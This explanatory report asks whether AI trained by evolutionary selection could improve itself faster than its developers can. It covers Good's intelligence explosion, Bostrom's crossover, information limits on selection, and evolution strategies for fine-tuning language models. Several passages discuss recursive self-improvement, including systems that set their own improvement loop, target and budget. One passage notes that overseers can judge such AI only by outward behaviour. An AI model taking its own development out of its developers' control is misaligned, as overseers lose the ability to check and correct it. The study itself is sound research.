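# Whether an AI trained by a variant of natural selection would improve itself faster than its developers can improve it

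## What the question asks

Evolutionary methods improve an AI system much as a breeder improves a strain of wheat. A program makes many changed copies of the system, called variants, gives each a fitness score based on how well it did, and keeps the best. It then copies the winners with new changes, and each round is called a generation. Computer scientists have bred programs this way for decades. More recently, language models have begun to write the changes, which has revived the old idea that machines might take over their own improvement and outpace their developers.

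The question is whether an AI trained by a variant of natural selection would improve itself faster than its developers could improve it. The answer depends a good deal on what "natural selection", "improve itself" and "faster" mean, since each can be read in several ways.

### Selection with and without a breeder

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the best-known definition of natural selection in 1970. It requires that individuals in a population differ from one another, that these differences affect how many offspring each one leaves, and that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affected the parents' success. None of these conditions requires genes or cells, so a population of computer programs can meet them.

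Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from, or who or what selects the variants that get copied. Both a drought and a farmer choosing seed corn satisfy them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich focus on this gap in *The Selfish Machine?*, using Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the textbook case, mutations are small and undirected, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody directs the process. AI development differs in nearly all these respects. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, they replace whole designs at once, and they copy good ideas from rival lineages, so lineages mix. Foresight can enter through the choice of variations or the choice of survivors. Boudry and Friederich think the second matters more, because an intelligent selector decides what the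 population becomes even if the changes are random. They judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes two older experiments that show the contrast. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, with no other goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbours. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by parasites of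 the parasites. In Avida, a later platform, the experimenters rewarded programs for carrying out logic tasks.

Comparing an AI's self-improvement with its developers' efforts requires a measure of improvement that the developers care about. The question is therefore about selection toward a goal they chose, as in breeding. It would make little sense to ask whether Tierra's parasites improved faster than Ray could have improved them, because they got better at being copied and Ray had set them no other goal.

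How long AI will stay on that side is in dispute. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, holds that today's systems are fully domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which limits any test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants this but answers that dog breeders worked under the same limit for millennia. The dispute is mostly about safety, but part of the biologists' case also bears on speed. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that AI lineages can pass on what a parent learned during its life and can change by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. The pace of biological evolution is therefore a poor guide to how slowly AI would evolve.

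### Where selection enters today's AI

The premise of an AI "trained by a variant of natural selection" fits only parts of current practice. A leading language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program measures the error. The program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction. This method, called gradient descent, does not select among a population of variants. It also uses information that a breeder lacks, since a breeder can see which plant grew tallest but can't tell from its height which genes to alter, or in which direction.

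Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This resembles selection in that there are many attempts and the successful ones are rewarded. But the attempts all come from one model, and training again uses a gradient to adjust its weights, so no network produces offspring.

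Around this core, selection has more room. Developers train several versions, compare them and build on the best. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, for whom selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. If training procedures are split into settings and code, and the software that turns a model into an agent joins the list, there are five things that developers could hand over to an evolutionary search:

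- the weights;
- the architecture, meaning the layout of the network: how many layers it has and how they connect;
- the training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which fixes how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights;
- the training code, including the learning rule itself;
- the agent's own program, or harness: the code around a language model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search.

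Evolution's competitor varies from case to case, so a win in one case is weak evidence about the rest. Nobody sets billions of weights by hand, so an evolutionary search over weights competes with gradient descent, which is also automatic. In the other four cases, evolution competes with engineers who have ideas and try them.

### Three meanings of "improves itself"

The phrase "improve itself" is loose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, argues that terms such as self-refine, self-reward and self-play hide enormous differences in ambition and risk. One way to sort these systems is by what *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls loop closure: how far the system itself generates the tasks, obtains the feedback, proposes and selects the changes, and implements them. For systems under selection, three cases are worth distinguishing.

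1. *A loop that people built improves the system.* The system is raw material here. Neural architecture search, an automated search over network layouts, is an example. In Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, it counts as weak self-improvement: optimisation within a fixed framework, with returns that must diminish.
2. *The system proposes its own changes, inside a loop that people built.* Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this arrangement. Each AI program designs its successors, while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Agents that rewrite their own code mostly belong here too.
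3. *The system also sets the loop, the target and the budget.* Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, have something close to this in mind when they imagine a system deciding how it searches, how much it experiments and how it carries improvements forward. Their mathematical version is more modest: the agent's main decision is how many variants to make.

A real system can fall partly under each case. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a set-up with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on research tasks. In the outer loop, an agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and proposes a rewrite. The rewrite may change one part of the system's selection process, how the inner agent picks among its own candidate solutions, but the rule for picking among agents stays fixed.

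All three meanings concern who runs the process. Whether the system gets better *at improving* is a separate question, which Yampolskiy uses to distinguish weak from strong self-improvement. A system with complete control of its own development might manage it badly, and one in a process run by people might still propose better changes every month. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense requires the improved version to make further improvements, whoever runs the process.

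An evolutionary origin supplies none of this. Selection increases whatever the score rewards, along with any traits linked to it. Centuries of breeding made greyhounds fast but gave them no skill at breeding dogs. Similarly, a network bred to read X-rays has no access to the code that mutated and scored it, and could not use that code if it did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a change to one component need not improve a system's ability to do research. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns this point into a test that separates whether a system acts better from whether its new procedure teaches better. One control uses the same improver without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, to find out how much that knowledge contributed.

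Even letting the AI design its own successors does not guarantee improvement. Harris's model allows a line of programs in which every design is worse than the last. Long-run success depends on a program's capacity to produce descendants that themselves produce successful descendants, which Harris calls the lineage exponent. A program can score well today while having little of this capacity. A developer who wants selection to produce self-improvement must therefore score programs on it or select for a skill that carries over to it. The obvious candidate is programming, since AI systems are programs.

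### Good's argument and Bostrom's crossover

The expectation that self-improvement would be *fast* goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

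In Good's argument, machines improve by designing better machines, and selection plays no part. The argument applies to any machine that is good at designing machines, however it gained that ability. It also doesn't require a single program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* interprets it as a feedback process that could run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. The argument is limited here because it assumes a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and therefore surpasses its developers, while the question in this report concerns systems that are better than engineers at some of the work and worse at the rest. Good's claim that the machine "could design even better machines" also doesn't establish how long each new design would take.

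Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought in a rate. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by effort. Bostrom's term "crossover" marks the point after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from its developers'. Past it, a smarter system supplies more effort, which makes it smarter still.

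The guide's worked example shows that a useful tool can be far from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees search the web too, so the improvement speeds up Google's own work. But if searching takes up 0.5% of their hours, the saving is 0.05%, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible, and would start to matter only if the company's products did most of its work.

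An evolutionary loop of the first kind might run for a year without human intervention and be no nearer to crossover, because the search program does the work of improving the system, which is only tested. Crossover also depends on the AI's share of the work, so reaching it doesn't require the AI to outperform the developers. If a lab's engineers all left and its AI continued alone, the AI's share would be 100%, but progress might be slower than before.

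### What would count as faster

Speed can be measured in at least three ways, by calendar time, by compute or money, and by human hours, and the results can differ widely. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's announcement, on 8 September 2026, that roughly 10,000 of its agents had produced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They liken the search to evolution, though its variants were approaches to a proof, not new AI systems. OpenAI says the search took about 88 hours, which is under four days. With 10,000 agents, that amounts to some 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by a single agent. Selection is well suited to trading compute for calendar time, since a whole population can be tested at once if somebody pays for the machines. It can need few human hours once the loop is running, though the count should include the time of the people who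 built the loop and wrote the scoring.

Theoretical work often uses a fourth unit, the generation. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations a population needs after its environment changes to bring its shortfall in growth below a set threshold. They use this measure to rank kinds of evolution, but they do not include human engineers in the comparison. The length of a generation also varies. It may last seconds when the variant is a small program and weeks when scoring a variant means training a large network.

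The comparison depends on which methods the developers use. They may use AI and evolutionary search themselves, and a team free to run the AI's self-improvement loop can always do at least as well as the loop alone. The comparison is therefore informative only if the developers use other methods, or if the aim is to learn whether people still add anything to a loop that is already running.

A fair comparison also requires the AI and its developers to start from the same design. A search that starts from a strong human design benefits from years of human work, while one that starts from nothing has many easy improvements left to find. Both sides must also be judged by the same measure. This is hard to arrange because engineers usually care about cost, reliability and readable code as well, and a search is easier when it ignores all three.

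The budgets must also match, and they should cover failed variants as well as the winner. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives each inner agent a fixed sum in dollars to pay for the text the model reads and writes and for running its solutions. A comparison with human developers would also need to include their salaries.

The last requirement is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that played no part in choosing the variants. If a thousand equally good variants take a slightly noisy exam, the top score will overstate that variant's ability. The overstatement can grow with the number of variants tried, so the lack of a held-out test can inflate the results of an evolutionary method more than those of an engineer who tried five ideas. The same study chooses among agents using a private score, separate from the public score that the agents can see and optimise, so an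 agent can't aim directly at the score used to select it. But because the private score is used for selection, it isn't a held-out test, and testing the winner fairly still requires a third set of tasks.

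## How fast selection can improve a population

Breeders use a formula for how much of the winners' advantage reaches the next generation. This is the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average score of the chosen parents and the average score of their whole generation. Heritability is the share of that gap that reappears in the offspring. The response is the rise in the population's average score.

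Suppose 1,000 variants of a program average 50 points on a test, and their scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Watkins notes in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* that the better half of such a population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping that half therefore gives a selection differential of 8 points, and if heritability is 0.25, the next generation will average 52. If the developer keeps only the best ten, the differential is about 27 points and the next generation averages nearly 57, so selecting fifty times as strictly makes progress a little over three times as fast.

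Feed and weather lower the heritability of milk yield on a farm because they also affect how much milk a cow gives. Computers copy programs exactly, so the main thing that lowers heritability among programs is luck in the test, which the copies don't inherit.

The equation covers a single generation. Later generations can improve as quickly only if new differences arise among the variants, because strict selection uses up the existing ones. Baez (2017), in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, shows that the square of the rate at which a population gains information equals the variance of its fitness, so a population of identical programs gains nothing. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, add that beyond some optimum, stricter selection increases the immediate gain but reduces the long-run gain, because the population loses diversity.

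### The limit in bits

Using the breeder's equation requires measuring heritability and the spread of scores. Another approach is to calculate the most that selection could achieve, measured in bits. Each bit halves the possibilities.

If a round of selection keeps the best 10 of 1,000 variants and refills the population with their modified copies, each survivor leaves 100 offspring instead of the one expected by chance. The round can therefore multiply the share of any kind of program by at most 100, a gain of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If every variant has a single parent, no line of descent can gain more than this per generation in the long run.

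The idea that selection has a speed limit comes from population genetics, where selection works through deaths and failures to breed. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 that replacing one version of a gene with a better one requires deaths equal to about 30 times the population. If a species can lose a tenth of each generation to this process, one replacement takes about 300 generations. In 1961, Motoo Kimura expressed the limit in bits, as one bit per generation for a population that doubles and is then halved.

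*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first published in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species gains less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. The limit is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown.

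Natural selection usually works far below this limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages, each giving its owners a 2% advantage. Each stage needs about 130 generations to spread, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation. A breeder who kept one variant in a hundred could in principle supply 40 bits in about six generations, if the scores clearly reflected every partial step. Selection that severe would wipe out most mammals, but a developer who rejects programs loses only computing time.

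### Mixing two parents

David MacKay reached a much higher figure in 1999 and repeated it in a textbook chapter on sex and information. In his model, a genome consists of G components, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation through mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination, which makes each variant by mixing the genomes of two parents.

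Worden rejects this result but explains where the square root comes from. If G = 10,000, random genomes have 5,000 good components on average, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of G. The better half of the population therefore has about 40 more good components than the average. Mixing passes this gain to the offspring and restores most of the spread, since every child is a new combination, so the next round of selection can add about 40 again. Mutation also creates spread, but in a genome that is already better than random it damages more good components than it repairs bad ones.

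*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) used the one-bit limit to argue that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of useful information in the human genome from copying errors. Yudkowsky's own simulation failed to confirm this. A summary of the dispute on the forum LessWrong attributes the failure to the assumption that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so a single death can remove several.

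The commenters also disagreed about what counts as a bit gained. Wei Dai pointed out that there are a vast number of ways to choose which half of a population dies, so specifying the choice takes far more than one bit. By the same count, naming 10 survivors out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might read a message of that length from the choice, but the gene pool would not gain that much information. Watkins draws the same distinction with a thought experiment. Alice, in prison, sends Bob a message by breeding fruit flies and releasing the last generation. Bob catches one fly and reads its genome, so anything Alice encoded only in the mixture of flies is lost.

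Yudkowsky's second objection was that ten components with a 60% chance each of being right do not amount to six bits. Dai's own calculation supports this, putting the total at 0.29 bits. By the formula that Watkins uses for the information in a single genome, the first gain in MacKay's model, 40 good components out of 10,000, is also worth only about half a bit. But the information grows with the square of that gain. After ten generations, the genome has about 400 extra good components, worth about 46 bits, compared with ten bits under a limit of one bit per generation. So recombination does exceed the limit in this model, though information accumulates more slowly at first than the count of good components suggests.

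Recombination also raises the amount of information that selection can maintain. With an error rate of one in a thousand per component, Watkins's formulas give a maximum of less than 700 bits for a population of identical copies and about 115,000 bits for a large population that recombines freely. The larger figure assumes that genomes are very long and that each component is only slightly biased towards the right value.

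Worden mainly objects to MacKay's assumption that the components' contributions add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness often behaves more like a product than a sum. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) compare two extremes for a bacterial genome of 5,000,000 sites that starts out random. If the sites don't interact, selection reaches the best possible genome, changing about three quarters of the sites on the way. If every site affects the value of every other, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations, at a genome that no single change can improve. Computer programs presumably lie between these extremes. A method that rewrites many lines at once might also improve a program that no one-letter change can improve.

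Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't depend on additive fitness. The information a population gains per generation is at most the number of parents drawn times the cost of selection, which measures how unequal the chances of reproducing are. If one variant in a hundred is kept, the cost of selection is 6.6 bits per parent drawn, so a population of 1,000 offspring with one parent each can gain at most about 6,600 bits. Selection this strict gains far less than that, because most of the cost of strong selection goes into how a gene spreads and little into which gene wins. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who assumed populations without chance fluctuations, found much tighter limits.

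The information in the scores also limits how fast selection can improve a population. Many evolutionary methods use scores only to rank the variants. A full ranking of 1,000 variants gives at most about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 per variant tested. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) derives a bound of this kind and argues that well-designed methods that also use the size of the scores can do better. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), existing proofs about how fast ranking methods can converge seem to give no stricter limits than this kind of counting.

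All these ceilings limit only what selection adds to the knowledge already built into the variants. Random mutations contain no such knowledge, so selection has to supply all of it. A language model trained on thousands of programming textbooks can propose a change that incorporates much of the knowledge in them before anyone scores it. An AI that combines selection with informed proposals can therefore improve faster than the limits on selection alone would allow.

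### Selection, learning and search in one model

Lo and Zhao calculate what happens when a population adds learning and search to selection. In each generation of their model, one of two actions succeeds, the same one for everybody. Action a succeeds with probability p, and action b succeeds otherwise. Only individuals that chose the successful action leave offspring. Each lineage inherits a probability f of choosing a. A lineage that always picked the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p.

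A lineage with any other behaviour grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall growth regret:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The logarithms are natural. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p, and when they are close it grows with the square of the gap between them, so closing 90% of the gap removes about 99% of the regret.

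In the worked example, the environment changes and p jumps from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still have the old one. The initial regret, Δ, is 0.081. How many generations does the population need to reduce its regret to 1% of Δ?

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours never change, so the adapted lineage has to outgrow the rest. Its size relative to the others rises by about 8% per generation. At that pace, it takes about 114 generations to reach half the population and about 145 to reach the 1% target. The long-run rate at which regret declines is 2Δ, where the factor of two comes from the square. This rate doesn't depend on how rare the adapted lineage was at first, but making the lineage ten times rarer adds a delay of about 28 generations. If no individual has the right behaviour, adaptation never happens.

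Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learned, as in population-based training, where networks inherit trained weights. The population can therefore improve without waiting for a rare lineage to spread. Learning closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in each generation, which gives a long-run rate of −2 log(1 − λ). With λ = 0.10, a tenth of the gap is left after about 22 generations.

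Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning step. The agent makes n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, between zero and ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The search adds 2Gₙ(ρ) to the Lamarckian rate, where Gₙ(ρ) is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. With the example's values of ρ = 0.5 and n = 1, the agent needs about 6.2 generations.

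| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to 10% of initial regret | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Lo and Zhao prove that the long-run rates rank in this order if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example. Weaker learning can slow a population down. With λ = 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach the 1% target, while the Darwinian one, which learns nothing, takes 145. Slow learning lets the majority nearly catch up with the adapted minority before the minority has spread, which leaves little difference for selection to act on.

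In this model, each additional variant helps, but by less than the one before. The agent needs 4.1 generations with five variants per generation, 3.9 with ten and about 3.7 with twenty. The gains shrink because the best of many random draws is already close to the maximum, so another draw can improve on it only slightly. If ρ is below 1, Gₙ(ρ) can never exceed −log(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, even the best possible variant leaves half of the gap, so an agent with unlimited variants would still need three generations. If ρ = 1, a single variant can close the whole gap and Gₙ has no ceiling. It then equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so the hundredth variant adds just 0.01.

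The resources each variant uses are another reason to keep the search small. If making and testing a variant takes 5% of the resources of a learning step, five variants per generation uses the fewest resources overall in the example. On a very hard problem, where a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, not searching at all uses the fewest.

### What the model leaves out

Selection among variants plays no part in the drop from 22 generations to 6.2. With n = 1, the agent accepts its only variant, which always helps and on average closes a quarter of the gap. This amounts to a second, stronger round of learning. Selection among variants accounts only for the further drop from 6.2 generations to 3.7, which requires twenty variants per generation.

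The Darwinian figure of 145 is also a poor guide to selection by developers. It reflects an advantage of 8% per generation, which is typical of natural selection under harsh conditions. A breeder who could recognise the adapted lineage and kept one individual in a hundred would bring it from one in 10,000 to the whole population in two rounds. But Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so their Darwinian population can only spread a good behaviour that some member already has. Finding such a behaviour could take much longer than spreading it.

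Every variant in the model is an improvement, whereas most random changes to a working program break it. If only one variant in ten helped, an agent would have to test about ten to find an improvement, instead of getting one on the first try, and it would need a reliable evaluator to recognise it. The model's evaluator makes no mistakes, but Lo and Zhao also show that an evaluator with the wrong target would lead the agent to the wrong behaviour just as quickly.

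The three kinds of generation also differ in length. A Darwinian generation consists only of copying and scoring, while a Lamarckian one also includes learning. In the example, the Lamarckian population loses its lead in calendar time if its generations last more than about 6.6 times as long as the Darwinian ones. The agent-directed population loses its lead if its generations last more than about 23 times as long.

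λ, ρ and n stay the same from one generation to the next, so the agent gets better at its task without getting better at improving. It also approaches a fixed optimum that it can never pass. The model describes how fast a population catches up after a change, a narrower question than how fast AI could advance.

The model leaves out human engineers, but a larger λ could represent them, since someone who understands why a system falls short can remove most of the fault in one revision. If learning closes 90% of the gap in each generation, the system reaches the 1% target in two generations without any search. The agent in the example, whose learning closes 10% of the gap, needs at least three generations no matter how many variants it tries.

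## Evolving a network's weights, compared with gradient descent

The usual way to evolve a network's weights is a method called evolution strategies (ES), which goes back to the work of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel at the Technical University of Berlin in the mid-1960s. Each generation has three steps:

1. The program makes n copies of the network and perturbs each one by adding a small random number to every weight.
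2. It scores every copy on the task.
3. It multiplies each copy's perturbation by that copy's score, averages the results, and moves the original weights a little in the direction of the average.

In symbols, that direction is

(1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ sets the size of the perturbations and F is the fitness score. The random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero.

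A toy network with two weights shows why this works. Suppose the network scores 50, raising the first weight by 0.1 adds 2 points, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 1. The true slopes are 20 and 10 points per unit. For simplicity, let σ be 0.1 and every random number be +1 or −1. A copy with both weights raised scores 53, and one with both lowered scores 47. The formula gives a slope of 30 for each weight from these two copies, which is too high because each estimate includes the other weight's effect. A copy with the first weight raised and the second lowered scores 51, and its mirror image scores 49. The formula gives 10 and −10 from this pair. Over all four copies, the errors cancel and the formula gives the true slopes of 20 and 10.

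All the copies contribute to a single new parent and none survives into the next generation, so ES is closer to recombination among the whole population than to breeding from the best few. Developers usually subtract the average score from each copy's score first, so copies that score below average push the weights away from their own perturbations.

### Why the noise grows

In a large network, the estimate of each weight's effect also includes the effects of all the other weights, and these errors cancel slowly. If d weights matter equally and there are n copies of the network, the noise in each weight's estimate is about √(d/n) times the true slope. With a million such weights and 100 copies, the noise is 100 times the true slope, and it takes about a million copies to make them equal. Weights that don't affect the score add no noise to the other estimates, so d counts only the weights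 that do.

Backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent, finds a separate correction for every weight in a single pass. The program runs the network once, stores the intermediate results, and works back from the error layer by layer, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so a full pass takes about as much as three plain runs of the network. Gradient descent therefore gets a less noisy answer from three runs' worth of computation than ES gets from a million runs.

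Adding copies can't make ES overtake gradient descent. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the average ES update converges to the gradient itself, provided that the score changes smoothly near the current weights. In that regime, ES estimates by trial and error what backpropagation calculates directly. With larger perturbations, ES instead raises the average score of a whole neighbourhood of networks, which favours weights that still work after small disturbances.

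### Robots and video games

ES is more competitive in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods also have to estimate the gradient by trial. Backpropagation can't run through a video game whose code isn't differentiable, so gradient methods vary the network's actions at random and make the rewarded ones more likely. A long game may involve thousands of actions and end in one score, with no direct way to tell which actions produced it. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of the simplest such estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. ES makes its random changes to the weights once, before the game starts, so the length of the game doesn't add to its noise. Which method is noisier therefore depends on whether the task has more actions or more weights that matter. Gradient methods can reduce their noise by discounting distant rewards or by training a second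 network to predict the score, but both can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested evolution strategies (ES) on 51 Atari games against A3C, a leading gradient method of the time. They gave ES a billion frames of play, about three times as many as A3C had used, but the amount of computation was about the same because ES skips backpropagation. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Spread over 720 processors, it took about an hour per game, compared with a day for A3C. On simulated robots, to match another gradient method, TRPO, ES needed nearly eight times as much experience on a walking task but less than a third as much on a swimming task.

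The researchers also used evolution strategies (ES) to teach a simulated humanoid to walk. On one machine with 18 processor cores, ES took about 11 hours, on par with reinforcement learning. On 1,440 cores, it took ten minutes. Total computation rose from about 200 core-hours to 240, while training time fell by a factor of 66. This speed-up is possible because the machines hardly need to communicate. They all generate the same random changes to the weights from shared starting numbers, so each machine sends the others only its score, whereas a gradient method would send a correction for every weight.

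These networks were tiny by current standards. Every robot controller except the humanoid's had two hidden layers of 64 units each. The results showed that ES could use extra data and hardware to finish training sooner, but not whether it could train networks with billions of weights.

### Training a language model from nothing

One practical obstacle was the quantity of random numbers ES needs. A layer of a large language model may hold a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, so each copy of the model needs 16.8 million random numbers for that layer alone, and the chips spend most of their time moving them. Sarkar and colleagues developed a shortcut, EGGROLL, that fills the grid by multiplying one random column by one random row, which takes 8,192 random numbers. The chips can then do most of the calculation once for all the copies and add a small correction for each. With large populations and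 models with billions of weights, EGGROLL made ES about a hundred times faster, and it ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it.

Each perturbation in EGGROLL has a very restricted form, but the sum of thousands of them does not. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in a simplified model that this restriction adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance for a grid 4,096 wide. They also introduce a version that scores one copy per random direction instead of a mirror-image pair. Given the same running time, this version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. These experiments compare two forms of ES, so they provide little evidence about how ES compares with gradient descent.

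Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights. The model had six layers, each 256 units wide, and did all its arithmetic in single-byte whole numbers. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a network of the same depth and width that they trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. But ES needed about 180 times as many hours on graphics chips (GPUs). The comparison also favors ES because the gradient-descent network was trained with the plainest form of the method, and language-model developers normally use faster variants.

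The result shows that ES can get more out of a fixed amount of text by using much more computation. That could be worth doing if text were scarce and computing were cheap, but a 180-fold cost is prohibitive for a developer who wants the best model for a given budget. The model tested was also very small. A population of two did far worse than the larger ones, as the noise calculation suggests it would for an untrained network.

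### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Results are much better when ES starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune seven language models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. They adjusted all of each model's weights, using only 30 copies per generation. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

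The researchers compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and gradient descent makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. PPO is an older method that also trains a second network to predict the scores. All three methods got the same number of question evaluations. The researchers used one set of hyperparameters for ES throughout, but tuned PPO and GRPO for each model.

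| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

(B stands for billions of weights.) In most cases, ES matched the gradient methods with less than a fifth as many evaluations. Taken alone, these figures would strongly support selection.

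A replication was less favourable to ES. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' ES program with a different implementation of GRPO from theirs, using the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the one-billion-weight Llama and the same 200 training examples per task for both methods. ES came within three or four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it, even on Countdown. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports similar accuracy for the two methods, though they change the weights in different ways. The wide gap in the original study may therefore have depended a good deal on how well GRPO was working there.

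Sarkar and colleagues compared the methods by running time. They used RWKV-7, a type of language model that needs little memory for each answer, leaving room for many copies. On a single GPU, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown with ES and 23% with GRPO. ES could test 1,024 answers at once, each from a different copy, while GRPO had room for 64. ES also did better on school mathematics problems with a model of seven billion weights, testing 8,192 answers at once across eight GPUs against GRPO's 256. With ES, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. GRPO needed too much memory to run on that model, so there was no comparison. On Qwen models, which use the standard transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well. ES's speed advantage therefore seems to depend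 on a model design that suits it.

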